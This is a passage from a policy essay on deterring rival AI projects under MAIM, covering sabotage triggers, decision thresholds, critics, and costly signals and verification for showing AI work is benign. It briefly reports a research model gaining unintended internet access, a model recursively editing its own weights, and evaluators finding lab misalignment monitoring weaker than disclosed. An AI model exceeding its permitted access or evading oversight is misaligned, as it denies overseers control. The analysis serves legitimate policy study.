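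A line drawn much earlier would be easier to see, but the leading labs have already crossed it. A line drawn at the end may come too late. Suppose AI does a share a of the research and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The work then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

With 26% of the work automated, the speedup factor is only about 1.35. It reaches 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes just before full automation, when the activity is hardest to distinguish from a slightly less automated version. The formula doesn't account for other limits, such as the chips that experiments need. It also leaves out the help AI gives with work that people lead, which may be why METR's estimate is higher than a 26% share implies.

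The share may also rise quickly. Anthropic's went from at most 1% to 26% in about seven months, so the odds (the share AI led divided by the share it didn't) rose about 35-fold. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the share would reach 90% in another six or seven months. This is a rough guess, because the remaining tasks are probably the hardest to automate. But a government that needed several months to confirm that a rival had crossed the line might not have that long.

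Huxiu suggests a different test, based on the kind of improvement. An AI system improves itself recursively if the improvement lasts and the improved system then helps with the next round. A model that thinks for longer about one problem doesn't qualify, since it returns to its old state afterwards. The definition is clear, but small experiments may already meet it. In one, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights over eight rounds, improving each time, and scored 6.6 percentage points higher on unfamiliar mathematics problems. No state would attack a data center over a result that small, so a usable trigger would also need some measure of scale.

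The labs' disclosures help outsiders more than MAIM's critics expected in 2025. OpenAI recently gave GPT-6.2 Astra its first "High" rating for self-improvement, and Anthropic publishes the share of research that Claude leads. But the companies choose what to count, and they might stop publishing if a foreign government based threats on the figures.

### Thresholds of training computation

A threshold based on computation would avoid arguments about what "fully" means, and lawmakers already use such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26, the same figure President Biden's executive order used in 2023.

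If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for a month, and costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A rival would have a good chance of noticing a run of that size. But any company that competes at the frontier can afford one, so a threat to sabotage every such run would threaten the whole industry.

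The line could instead be well above current practice, perhaps at 10^28 operations. No company would have crossed it yet, and each could see how close it was getting. But the line would become outdated as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability fell each year to a third of the previous year's level, an ability that first took 10^28 operations would take less than 4 × 10^26 three years later. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar point about deterrence in general. Attacks on data centers can slow AI progress but probably can't stop it for good, because improvements in algorithms and chips don't depend on large data centers.

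A limit on single training runs is also a poor match for automated research. A lab could run a thousand experiments of 10^23 operations each, or 10^26 in total, without any one run coming close to the limit. The agents that designed the experiments would be using a finished model, so their computation wouldn't count as training.

MIRI would therefore set the trigger even earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Both are much easier to monitor than research, and a state that gave them up couldn't secretly come close to superintelligence. The essay acknowledges that this would delay other benefits of advanced AI. MIRI can accept that delay more easily than most governments could, because it already wants frontier development to stop. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, also consider a rollback in which states delete models that can automate research,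 but they think a rival would struggle to verify that every copy was gone.

### How sure a government has to be

Whatever the trigger, a government will usually have to act on incomplete evidence. Suppose it believes with probability p that a project is dangerous. Sabotaging a harmless project costs F, the cost of a false alarm, and leaving a dangerous one alone costs M, the cost of a miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of waiting is pM. Acting is better when

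p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sabotage is 20%. In the earlier example, a single sighting of a weak indicator raised an analyst's suspicion from 10% to 23%, which would exceed that threshold.

In that example, the indicator appeared in 8 of the 10 dangerous projects and in 27 harmless ones. Suppose F is 25 and M is 100. If a government sabotaged all 35 projects with the indicator, it would lose 675 from the false alarms and 200 from the two dangerous projects it missed, or 875 in total. If it did nothing, it would lose 1,000. Under the rule, the government would attack 27 harmless projects to reduce its losses by one-eighth.

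That small gain disappears under slightly less favourable assumptions. If sabotage stops only half of the dangerous projects, the value of acting against one falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises to 33%. If the attacker loses 25 to retaliation even when the target was dangerous, the threshold is 25%. This is the same reasoning as in the simplified model of the Iraq war, where the attacker bore the losses of the war whether or not it had been right.

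The threshold also depends on the response. The costs in the next table are invented, and a miss costs 100 throughout.

| Response | Cost if the project is harmless | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation | 1 | 1% |
| Covert sabotage | 25 | 20% |
| Open cyberattack | 100 | 50% |
| Missile strike | 900 | 90% |

This supports a ladder of responses, since a government can ask questions on weak evidence and save force for strong evidence. But one step can lead to another. If covert sabotage has a 10% chance of leading to a missile exchange, with a loss of 900, the expected loss from a false alarm rises from 25 to 115. The threshold for covert sabotage is then about 53%, and a single weak indicator falls far short of it.

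The rule also explains why a threshold that suits a regulator can be reckless for an attacker. When a company crosses California's threshold without being dangerous, the false alarm means some extra paperwork. F is tiny, so the law can sensibly cover many harmless models. If the same threshold triggered a threat to destroy data centers, F would be enormous.

Replacing a purpose trigger with an activity trigger changes what counts as a false alarm. Under an activity trigger, p is the probability that a lab has automated its research, and better inspections might settle whether it has. A commercial lab that had automated its research would count as a correct target. Its customers would lose the same services under either trigger, so a government that left their losses out of F would understate its threshold.

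### Critics and replies

Most of MAIM's critics agree that states will be tempted to interfere with one another's AI projects, but doubt that basing a system of threats on this temptation would make anyone safer.

Wildeford and Delaney contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a state can see missiles coming and knows who fired them. AI development has no such event, because a rival can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war (salami slicing). MIRI raises the same objection to the recursion trigger in particular, since the help AI gives researchers increases smoothly.

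Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no state has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a word like "AGI" would be too vague, but they expect talks between governments to make the lines clearer. If talks fail, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

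The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because a state has no everyday reason to attack a foreign grid and can easily stay well away from that line. An AI company that stayed well away from automated research would have to stop using the tools that write most of its code. The legal standard of what is "reasonable" also differs from a deterrent threat, because courts apply it after hearing both sides and a defendant can appeal. A vague threat might make governments cautious about an openly military project, but a company wouldn't know which of its ordinary improvements to give up.

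MIRI's most damaging objection is that the threat of sabotage depends on the inspections it is meant to secure. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections. But a credible threat needs a line that the state can monitor, and the state can't monitor it without inspections. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but MIRI considers this unprecedented and likely to meet resistance. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can begin with espionage and a rough line, then negotiate better ones. They also compare MAIM with American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison doesn't support their case for inspections, because after the 2025 attacks Iran suspended cooperation and inspectors could no longer track its uranium.

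How much sabotage achieves is also disputed. MIRI doubts that it would do more than delay a project, since a developer can return to an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games about AI that the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, but more slowly, though the essay concedes that the sample is small.

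A delay can still be useful. The defenders who replied to Wildeford and Delaney argue that the gap between rivals matters, not how advanced either one is. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to American work would have closed the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat against one especially dangerous method could push developers towards safer ones. But a state that expected to gain permanent dominance might accept many delays, and MIRI thinks deterring it would take broader punishment.

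Threats of sabotage may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China would have to consider that before launching a cyberattack on an American data center, let alone a missile strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works by disabling a project, so the attacker doesn't need to retaliate or even be identified. That answers the objection that sabotage is hard to trace, but the victim might still guess who was responsible and strike back.

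Mazarr had already criticised MAIM in a commentary with two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published within weeks of the proposal (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one way this could go wrong. As labs improve their defences against spies and hackers, covert sabotage stops working and missiles are the only option left. One government then wrongly concludes that its rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data center and launches missiles at it.

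Hendrycks and Khoja have said that an unregulated race would carry the same danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They think a race to AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear war, but say they can't determine which course is worse. They see some value in a temporary slowdown if people use the time to make AI safer. Hendrycks and Khoja ask for little more than that, since they hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

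### Riding out the transition

RAND researchers have since proposed strategies that need no trigger. In one, which Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each continued its own research and improved its intelligence about the other. The strategy's most important element is resilience, which means that each country would protect its critical infrastructure and make its AI industry hard to disable by spreading out, defending and sometimes hiding parts of it.

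Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have a similar aim in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND. They want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can survive the arrival of advanced AI however that happens. Their strategy does not aim to win or slow the AI race.

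These strategies work better against hidden purposes, because a country can protect its power grid without knowing which foreign company has a secret backer. In the decision rule, resilience lowers M, the harm from a miss. If good defences halved M from 100 to 50, the threshold for covert sabotage would rise from 20% to 33%, and a single weak indicator would no longer justify sabotage.

But hiding and dispersing data centers would make inspections harder, and a rival could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. MAIM's supporters want those data centers to stay exposed for that reason. Resilience might also be useless against a state that pulled far ahead very quickly. Mazarr thinks such a rapid lead is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce real military advantages.

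The evidence from late 2026 doesn't settle whether AI research will accelerate suddenly. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose too fast for a comfortable transition, but the best models in Owen and Bye's test fell far short of a method that people had invented. Even if research does accelerate suddenly, most military uses would probably take much longer to arrive, though cyberattacks are the main exception. If MAIM's supporters are right about speed, defences against cyberattack are therefore the most important part of the RAND strategies.

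## Can a state show that its AI work is benign?

A government with no plan to dominate anyone has good reason to convince its rivals of that, if only to keep them from sabotaging its companies' data centers. It can't just tell them, because a government with such a plan would say the same thing. It has to do something that a hostile government would be unwilling to do.

### Costly signals

Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. Jervis's account of the security dilemma contains the basic idea. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can choose to buy only defensive ones, and an aggressor that did the same would have nothing to attack with. Charles Glaser argued more generally that states can reveal their motives through the forces they build, and Andrew Kydd used costly signals to explain how the Cold War ended. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev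 announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A peaceful government could do without those tanks, but one that planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep them.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) describes four kinds of costly signal. They differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on the sender's later actions.

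| Kind | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise lower the price? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Accounting for the use of chips, year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, in part | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

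In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to this, because a hostile state has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack. Suppose avoiding sabotage is worth 100 to any state, and a state planning to dominate its rivals expects to gain another 400 if they leave it alone. The peaceful state will spend up to 100 on reassurance and the hostile one up to 500, so the hostile state can match whatever the peaceful one spends.

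A penalty for breaking a promise could work better. If the hostile state would lose more than 400 by breaking its word, domination is no longer worth it. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and a state that dominates all the others may not care what they think of it.

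They suggest a more concrete forfeit, though they admit that it is far outside normal policy. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But a loss that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. A dominant state might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time.

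Partial reassurance can be useful. Suppose a rival sees a 20% chance that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 30% chance that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. The overall risk is 3%. If the rival would turn to sabotage at anything above 2%, a signal that cut the 30% to 15% would lower the overall risk to 1.5%, below the rival's threshold.

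### Three options for a nuclear programme

Tristan Volpe lists three ways for a state to build up civilian nuclear technology without provoking its neighbours. It can limit its capacity to make weapons and accept intrusive monitoring. It can leave its plants open to attack or depend on foreign suppliers, so that others can hold the programme hostage. Or it can bring in third parties to back its promises.

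Iran accepted limits and monitoring in the 2015 nuclear deal, including a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment. A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad accepts some vulnerability, because the supplier can cut it off. West Germany accepted inspections by a third party, the IAEA. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow they weren't secretly building a bomb and so give it less reason to attack.

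All three options are much riskier for a secret weapons programme than for a real power industry, because inspectors may catch the programme, a rival can bomb it, and a supplier or protector can withdraw. A state that merely announces good intentions takes none of these risks.

### The renunciation that Moscow doubted

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stocks and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union also signed, but expanded its own programme behind a civilian front, Biopreparat. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the Soviet Union had begun using recombinant DNA (genes combined from different organisms) to develop weapons before the treaty came into force in 1975.

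There is some evidence that Moscow didn't believe Nixon. Alibek, a former Biopreparat official, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were hiding their work better. But Alibek joined the organisation years after Nixon's decision, and the story was useful to the Soviet programme, which told new scientists that they were developing defenses against American weapons.

American intelligence may have encouraged the disbelief. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which describes a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that in the late 1960s the United States ran a covert operation to convince the Soviet Union that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, names Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly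 worked for the Americans, as one of the channels. According to the false reports, the American programme was continuing despite Nixon's announcement. A Soviet intelligence officer could easily have trusted a secret report more than a presidential speech.

The deception probably wasn't the main cause of the Soviet build-up. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say only that it may have reinforced an existing belief. They learned more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from declassified official records, so it is uncertain what Soviet leaders believed in 1970. National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* tries to explain why Moscow built up its programme at about the time Nixon ended the American one.

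Nixon's decision was also a weak signal. American officials saw little military value in germ weapons for a country with nuclear ones, so the United States gave up little by renouncing them. The treaty had no inspections, and the United States continued defensive research, which uses many of the same methods as weapons work. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small store of shellfish toxin in breach of Nixon's order.

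A government that wanted to reassure its rivals about its AI work would have to stop its own intelligence services from frightening them. A false report of a secret breakthrough, planted by those services, might lead a rival to waste money, but it could also persuade the rival that all the government's public assurances were lies.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were more successful, because each let the other see what it was doing. Both had developed uranium enrichment in secret and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina revealed its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1983. In 1987 its president, Raúl Alfonsín, took Brazil's president, José Sarney, to see it, and the next year Sarney showed Alfonsín the Brazilian navy's enrichment center. Technical staff from each country also visited the other's sites.

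The hosts of these friendly visits chose what their guests saw, and a tour of an enrichment plant couldn't show why the Brazilian air force had dug a deep shaft in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. Brazil's next elected president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed the shaft in 1990. That year the two governments agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material, and in 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to run it. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The IAEA then joined the arrangement to assure outsiders that the two neighbours weren't covering for each other.

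Joint accounting is much harder to fake than a tour, because inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant, even without seeing the machines. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels to protect their design, and it eventually reached an agreement with the IAEA that kept much of the equipment out of sight.

AI work involves no material that inspectors could weigh. The two countries also had other advantages. Neither expected the other to gain permanent dominance. Both had recently returned to civilian rule, and their new presidents had their own reasons to bring military projects under control.

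### What governments and AI companies could offer

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how AI developers can show good intentions, covers the "fakeability" of signals, meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it implies. The table rates six measures on fakeability and on whether a foreign rival could check them. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Could a deceiver copy it? | Could a foreign rival check it? |
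|---|---|---|
| Publishing research and model weights | Partly, by holding back its best work | Only what the developer releases |
| Giving outside evaluators access | Yes, if they study models and not plans | Only through people it may not trust |
| Pausing training | Yes, at modest cost | Partly, at large sites |
| Separating military and commercial computing | Yes, by copying models between them | Not without inspectors |
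| Leaving data centers unprotected | Yes, until it expects an attack | Yes, by satellite |
| Announcing limits on use | Yes, at almost no cost | The wording, but not the use |

A company that published the weights of its best model as soon as it was ready would give its government no lead over anyone. A state seeking dominance would lose a lot by allowing this, so immediate release is probably the most convincing measure in the table. But a deceiver could release its second-best model, and no test of that model would reveal the better one. An honest developer might also refuse to publish because criminals could download the model.

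Withholding a model is an ambiguous signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that the same signal can mean different things in different contexts. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, people worried about misuse could see this as caution, while a foreign government without access could see American companies keeping a dangerous tool for themselves.

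Outside evaluators have recently gained much better access to AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

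These evaluators are willing to criticise. In a review published on 20 October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and said that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment. METR also saw examples, missing from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. A reader in Beijing learns less than the evaluators did, and has to trust them about the rest. Argentina didn't have to trust Brazilian auditors in the same way, because it sent its own. The evaluators' job is to study the models and the company's safeguards, so they might find nothing wrong even if the company's government had secret plans for its products.

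A pause is easier to see but not very expensive. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It paused for safety reasons, and nothing suggests that it was trying to reassure a foreign government. If such a pause left 100,000 H100s idle for 11 days, it would waste 26.4 million chip-hours, or about $53 million at $2 each. A state that expected to dominate its rivals would gladly pay that. A foreign satellite might notice the drop in heat at a large site, unless the owner kept the chips busy with other work.

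Missile arms control offers a hopeful precedent for separating military from commercial computing. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the talks failed largely because Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets flew from well-known pads, so American intelligence could tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

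AI companies could do military work only in certain buildings, but a model can be moved between buildings as a file, so this separation alone is weak evidence that the work elsewhere is benign. It would still make inspections less risky, because a government could admit foreign inspectors to a commercial data center without exposing military work.

Leaving a data center unprotected corresponds to Volpe's option of accepting vulnerability. Satellites can detect most attempts to harden one. But companies already leave their buildings exposed to save money, so a deceiver gives up nothing by sending this signal until it expects an attack. Threatening the data center also provides much less leverage once the owner has copied the finished model. Countries that followed the RAND strategies of dispersing and defending their AI industries would give up this signal altogether.

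Limits on use are easy to promise but harder to check than other commitments. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. But anyone who has the weights can easily train the model to stop refusing requests that violate sovereignty. A state would have to show both that the original model refused such requests and that nobody had altered it since.

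Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous killing even though the American government penalized it for doing so. This is good evidence about the company's intentions but poor evidence about the government's.

Congress could make a promise harder to break by requiring the president to consult it before using force, but the requirement would need careful wording. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill that covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording might not cover a cyberattack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers in combat and last only a few hours.

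Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would be enough but think that several together might be. Combining measures helps only if a state with hidden aims would be unwilling to take at least some of them. Such a state could publish its second-best model, admit friendly evaluators and pause for two weeks without much hindering its secret plan.

### Why openness is expensive

Even honest states seldom open everything to inspection to show that their work is benign. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the access that lets an inspector confirm a state is keeping its promises can also show how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to catch cheating without leaving the inspected state too exposed.

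They model two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other watches. If the watching state relies on its own intelligence agencies, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon, τ is the chance that the other state detects that work, and G is what the cheater gains from the weapon. S is the value the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, k is the cost of the secret work, and δ is the value today of receiving 1 next period. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most a cheater can expect to lose from the end of the deal, which ends if the cheater succeeds or gets caught.

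Suppose δ is 0.9, λ and k are 0.1, and S is 1. If the weapon is worth 4 to the cheater, the deal holds only if the chance of detection is at least 21% per period. If the weapon is worth 8, the chance must be at least 65%. If it is worth 8 and the states save only 0.5 by cooperating, the deal fails even when detection is certain. Governments that think AI could bring lasting dominance are in effect assuming that G, the weapon's value to the cheater, is very large.

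Inspectors raise τ, but if the watching state also learns from their visits how to win a war, it may break the deal itself. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreements of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself.

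The third case is Iraq after 1991. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This explanation adds to the one that he was bluffing Iran.

### What happened with other dual-use technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested a similar argument on every technology they thought states had used as a weapon, or to carry one, since the industrial revolution. They identified 24 technologies from several existing lists and the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Because some technologies changed character over time, they counted 29 episodes. For each episode, they judged how easily outsiders could tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses used the technology, then looked for attempts at arms control.

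| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | 2 |
| High | High, at least on the military or the civilian side | 16 | 16, of which 3 imposed on defeated powers |
| Low | Mostly low | 6 | 3 |
| Low | Mostly high | 5 | 1, without inspections |

The five episodes in the bottom row are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, and biological technology since 1953. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale.

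Talks on anti-satellite weapons show how an honest state can fail to prove that its intentions are benign. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the planned American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that they wouldn't use the Shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information inspectors would gain could create an unacceptable risk.

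The boundaries between the groups depend on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical and biological technology as having narrow military use and wide civilian use that are hard to tell apart. Yet they put biological technology since 1953 in the dead zone and chemical technology in the group above it, because armies used chemical weapons only for narrow purposes. If chemical technology belonged in the dead zone too, that group would include the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has intrusive inspections of a large civilian industry. Negotiators made those inspections acceptable partly by limiting them to protect trade secrets. This precedent makes the outlook for AI a little less bleak.

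The study also leaves out technologies that aren't weapons in themselves. Vaynman and Volpe quickly rate some of these in an appendix and put semiconductors and high-performance computers in the same group as cyber weapons. They don't count the technologies rated there as evidence, because states had little to gain from limiting them. Governments that now fear each other's AI may see more to gain from limits.

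States have sometimes had to accept inspections of dual-use industry, however burdensome. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors to monitor Germany's 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and civilian goods. One firm, Rheinmetall, still produced artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits. Germany allowed these because it had lost the war, but neither the United States nor China would accept them today.

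For AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements that limit how states use the technology, not whether they possess it. States would promise not to use AI for certain attacks and would watch for those attacks. They would not need to determine what a model is for, but they could respond only after an attack had done its damage. That may be tolerable for many cyberattacks, but it would not reassure a government that expected to lose permanently.

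### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this work to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would announce any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Daley thinks this could appeal to both only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, because a country that was ahead and expected this would have no reason to warn the other.

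To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask for data on the chips, the connections between them and the work they were doing. The data would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and where the bottlenecks were. AI would make the data more revealing by combining it with power records, satellite images and job advertisements, and analysts could study stored data again years later with better tools.

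Daley describes the result as a loop. A state that fears spying shares less, which makes its rival more uncertain. Politicians who oppose the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive access. Something similar happened in 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number came from a technical calculation. That year's treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes.

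To slow the loop, Daley wants monitoring systems that pass on only the fact an agreement requires and let the inspected state see what they collected. Daley also wants engineers from both sides to test the systems before governments take fixed positions, but concedes that nobody knows whether the filtering would work against a determined state.

A monitored announcement would give warning of a large training run, but it wouldn't reveal whether a run presented as commercial had another purpose. Daley adds that the size of a run is only a temporary guide to danger, since models can also become more capable by using more computation on each answer.

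### Today's promise and tomorrow's government

Even if a state overcame all these obstacles and proved that its present leaders had no hostile plan, their successors might form one. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem and think AI makes it worse. Officials with a long record of restraint have never held the kind of power that advanced AI might give them, so their record may not predict how they would use it.

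A state could try to lock its promise into the technology by making AI systems that refuse to help dominate another country and that build successors only if those would refuse too. Nobody knows how to make models refuse that reliably. A method that worked could also lock in a bad rule, and it would make it harder to correct a system that had gone wrong.

A temporary promise may be easier to keep and still useful. A rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs reassurance only until then. Regular talks can also renew assurances as governments change. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty about a rival's new leaders can encourage arms control, because some states hedge with lightly monitored agreements and others take a chance on intensive verification.

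ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, has survived every change of government in both countries since 1991. Because its inspections continue, no president has had to prove that later ones would be peaceful. If a new president shut the inspectors out, the other country would have some warning before a bomb was ready. A new government that took over a finished AI model might need only days to adapt it for military use, so inspectors would have to monitor its use of the model from the start.
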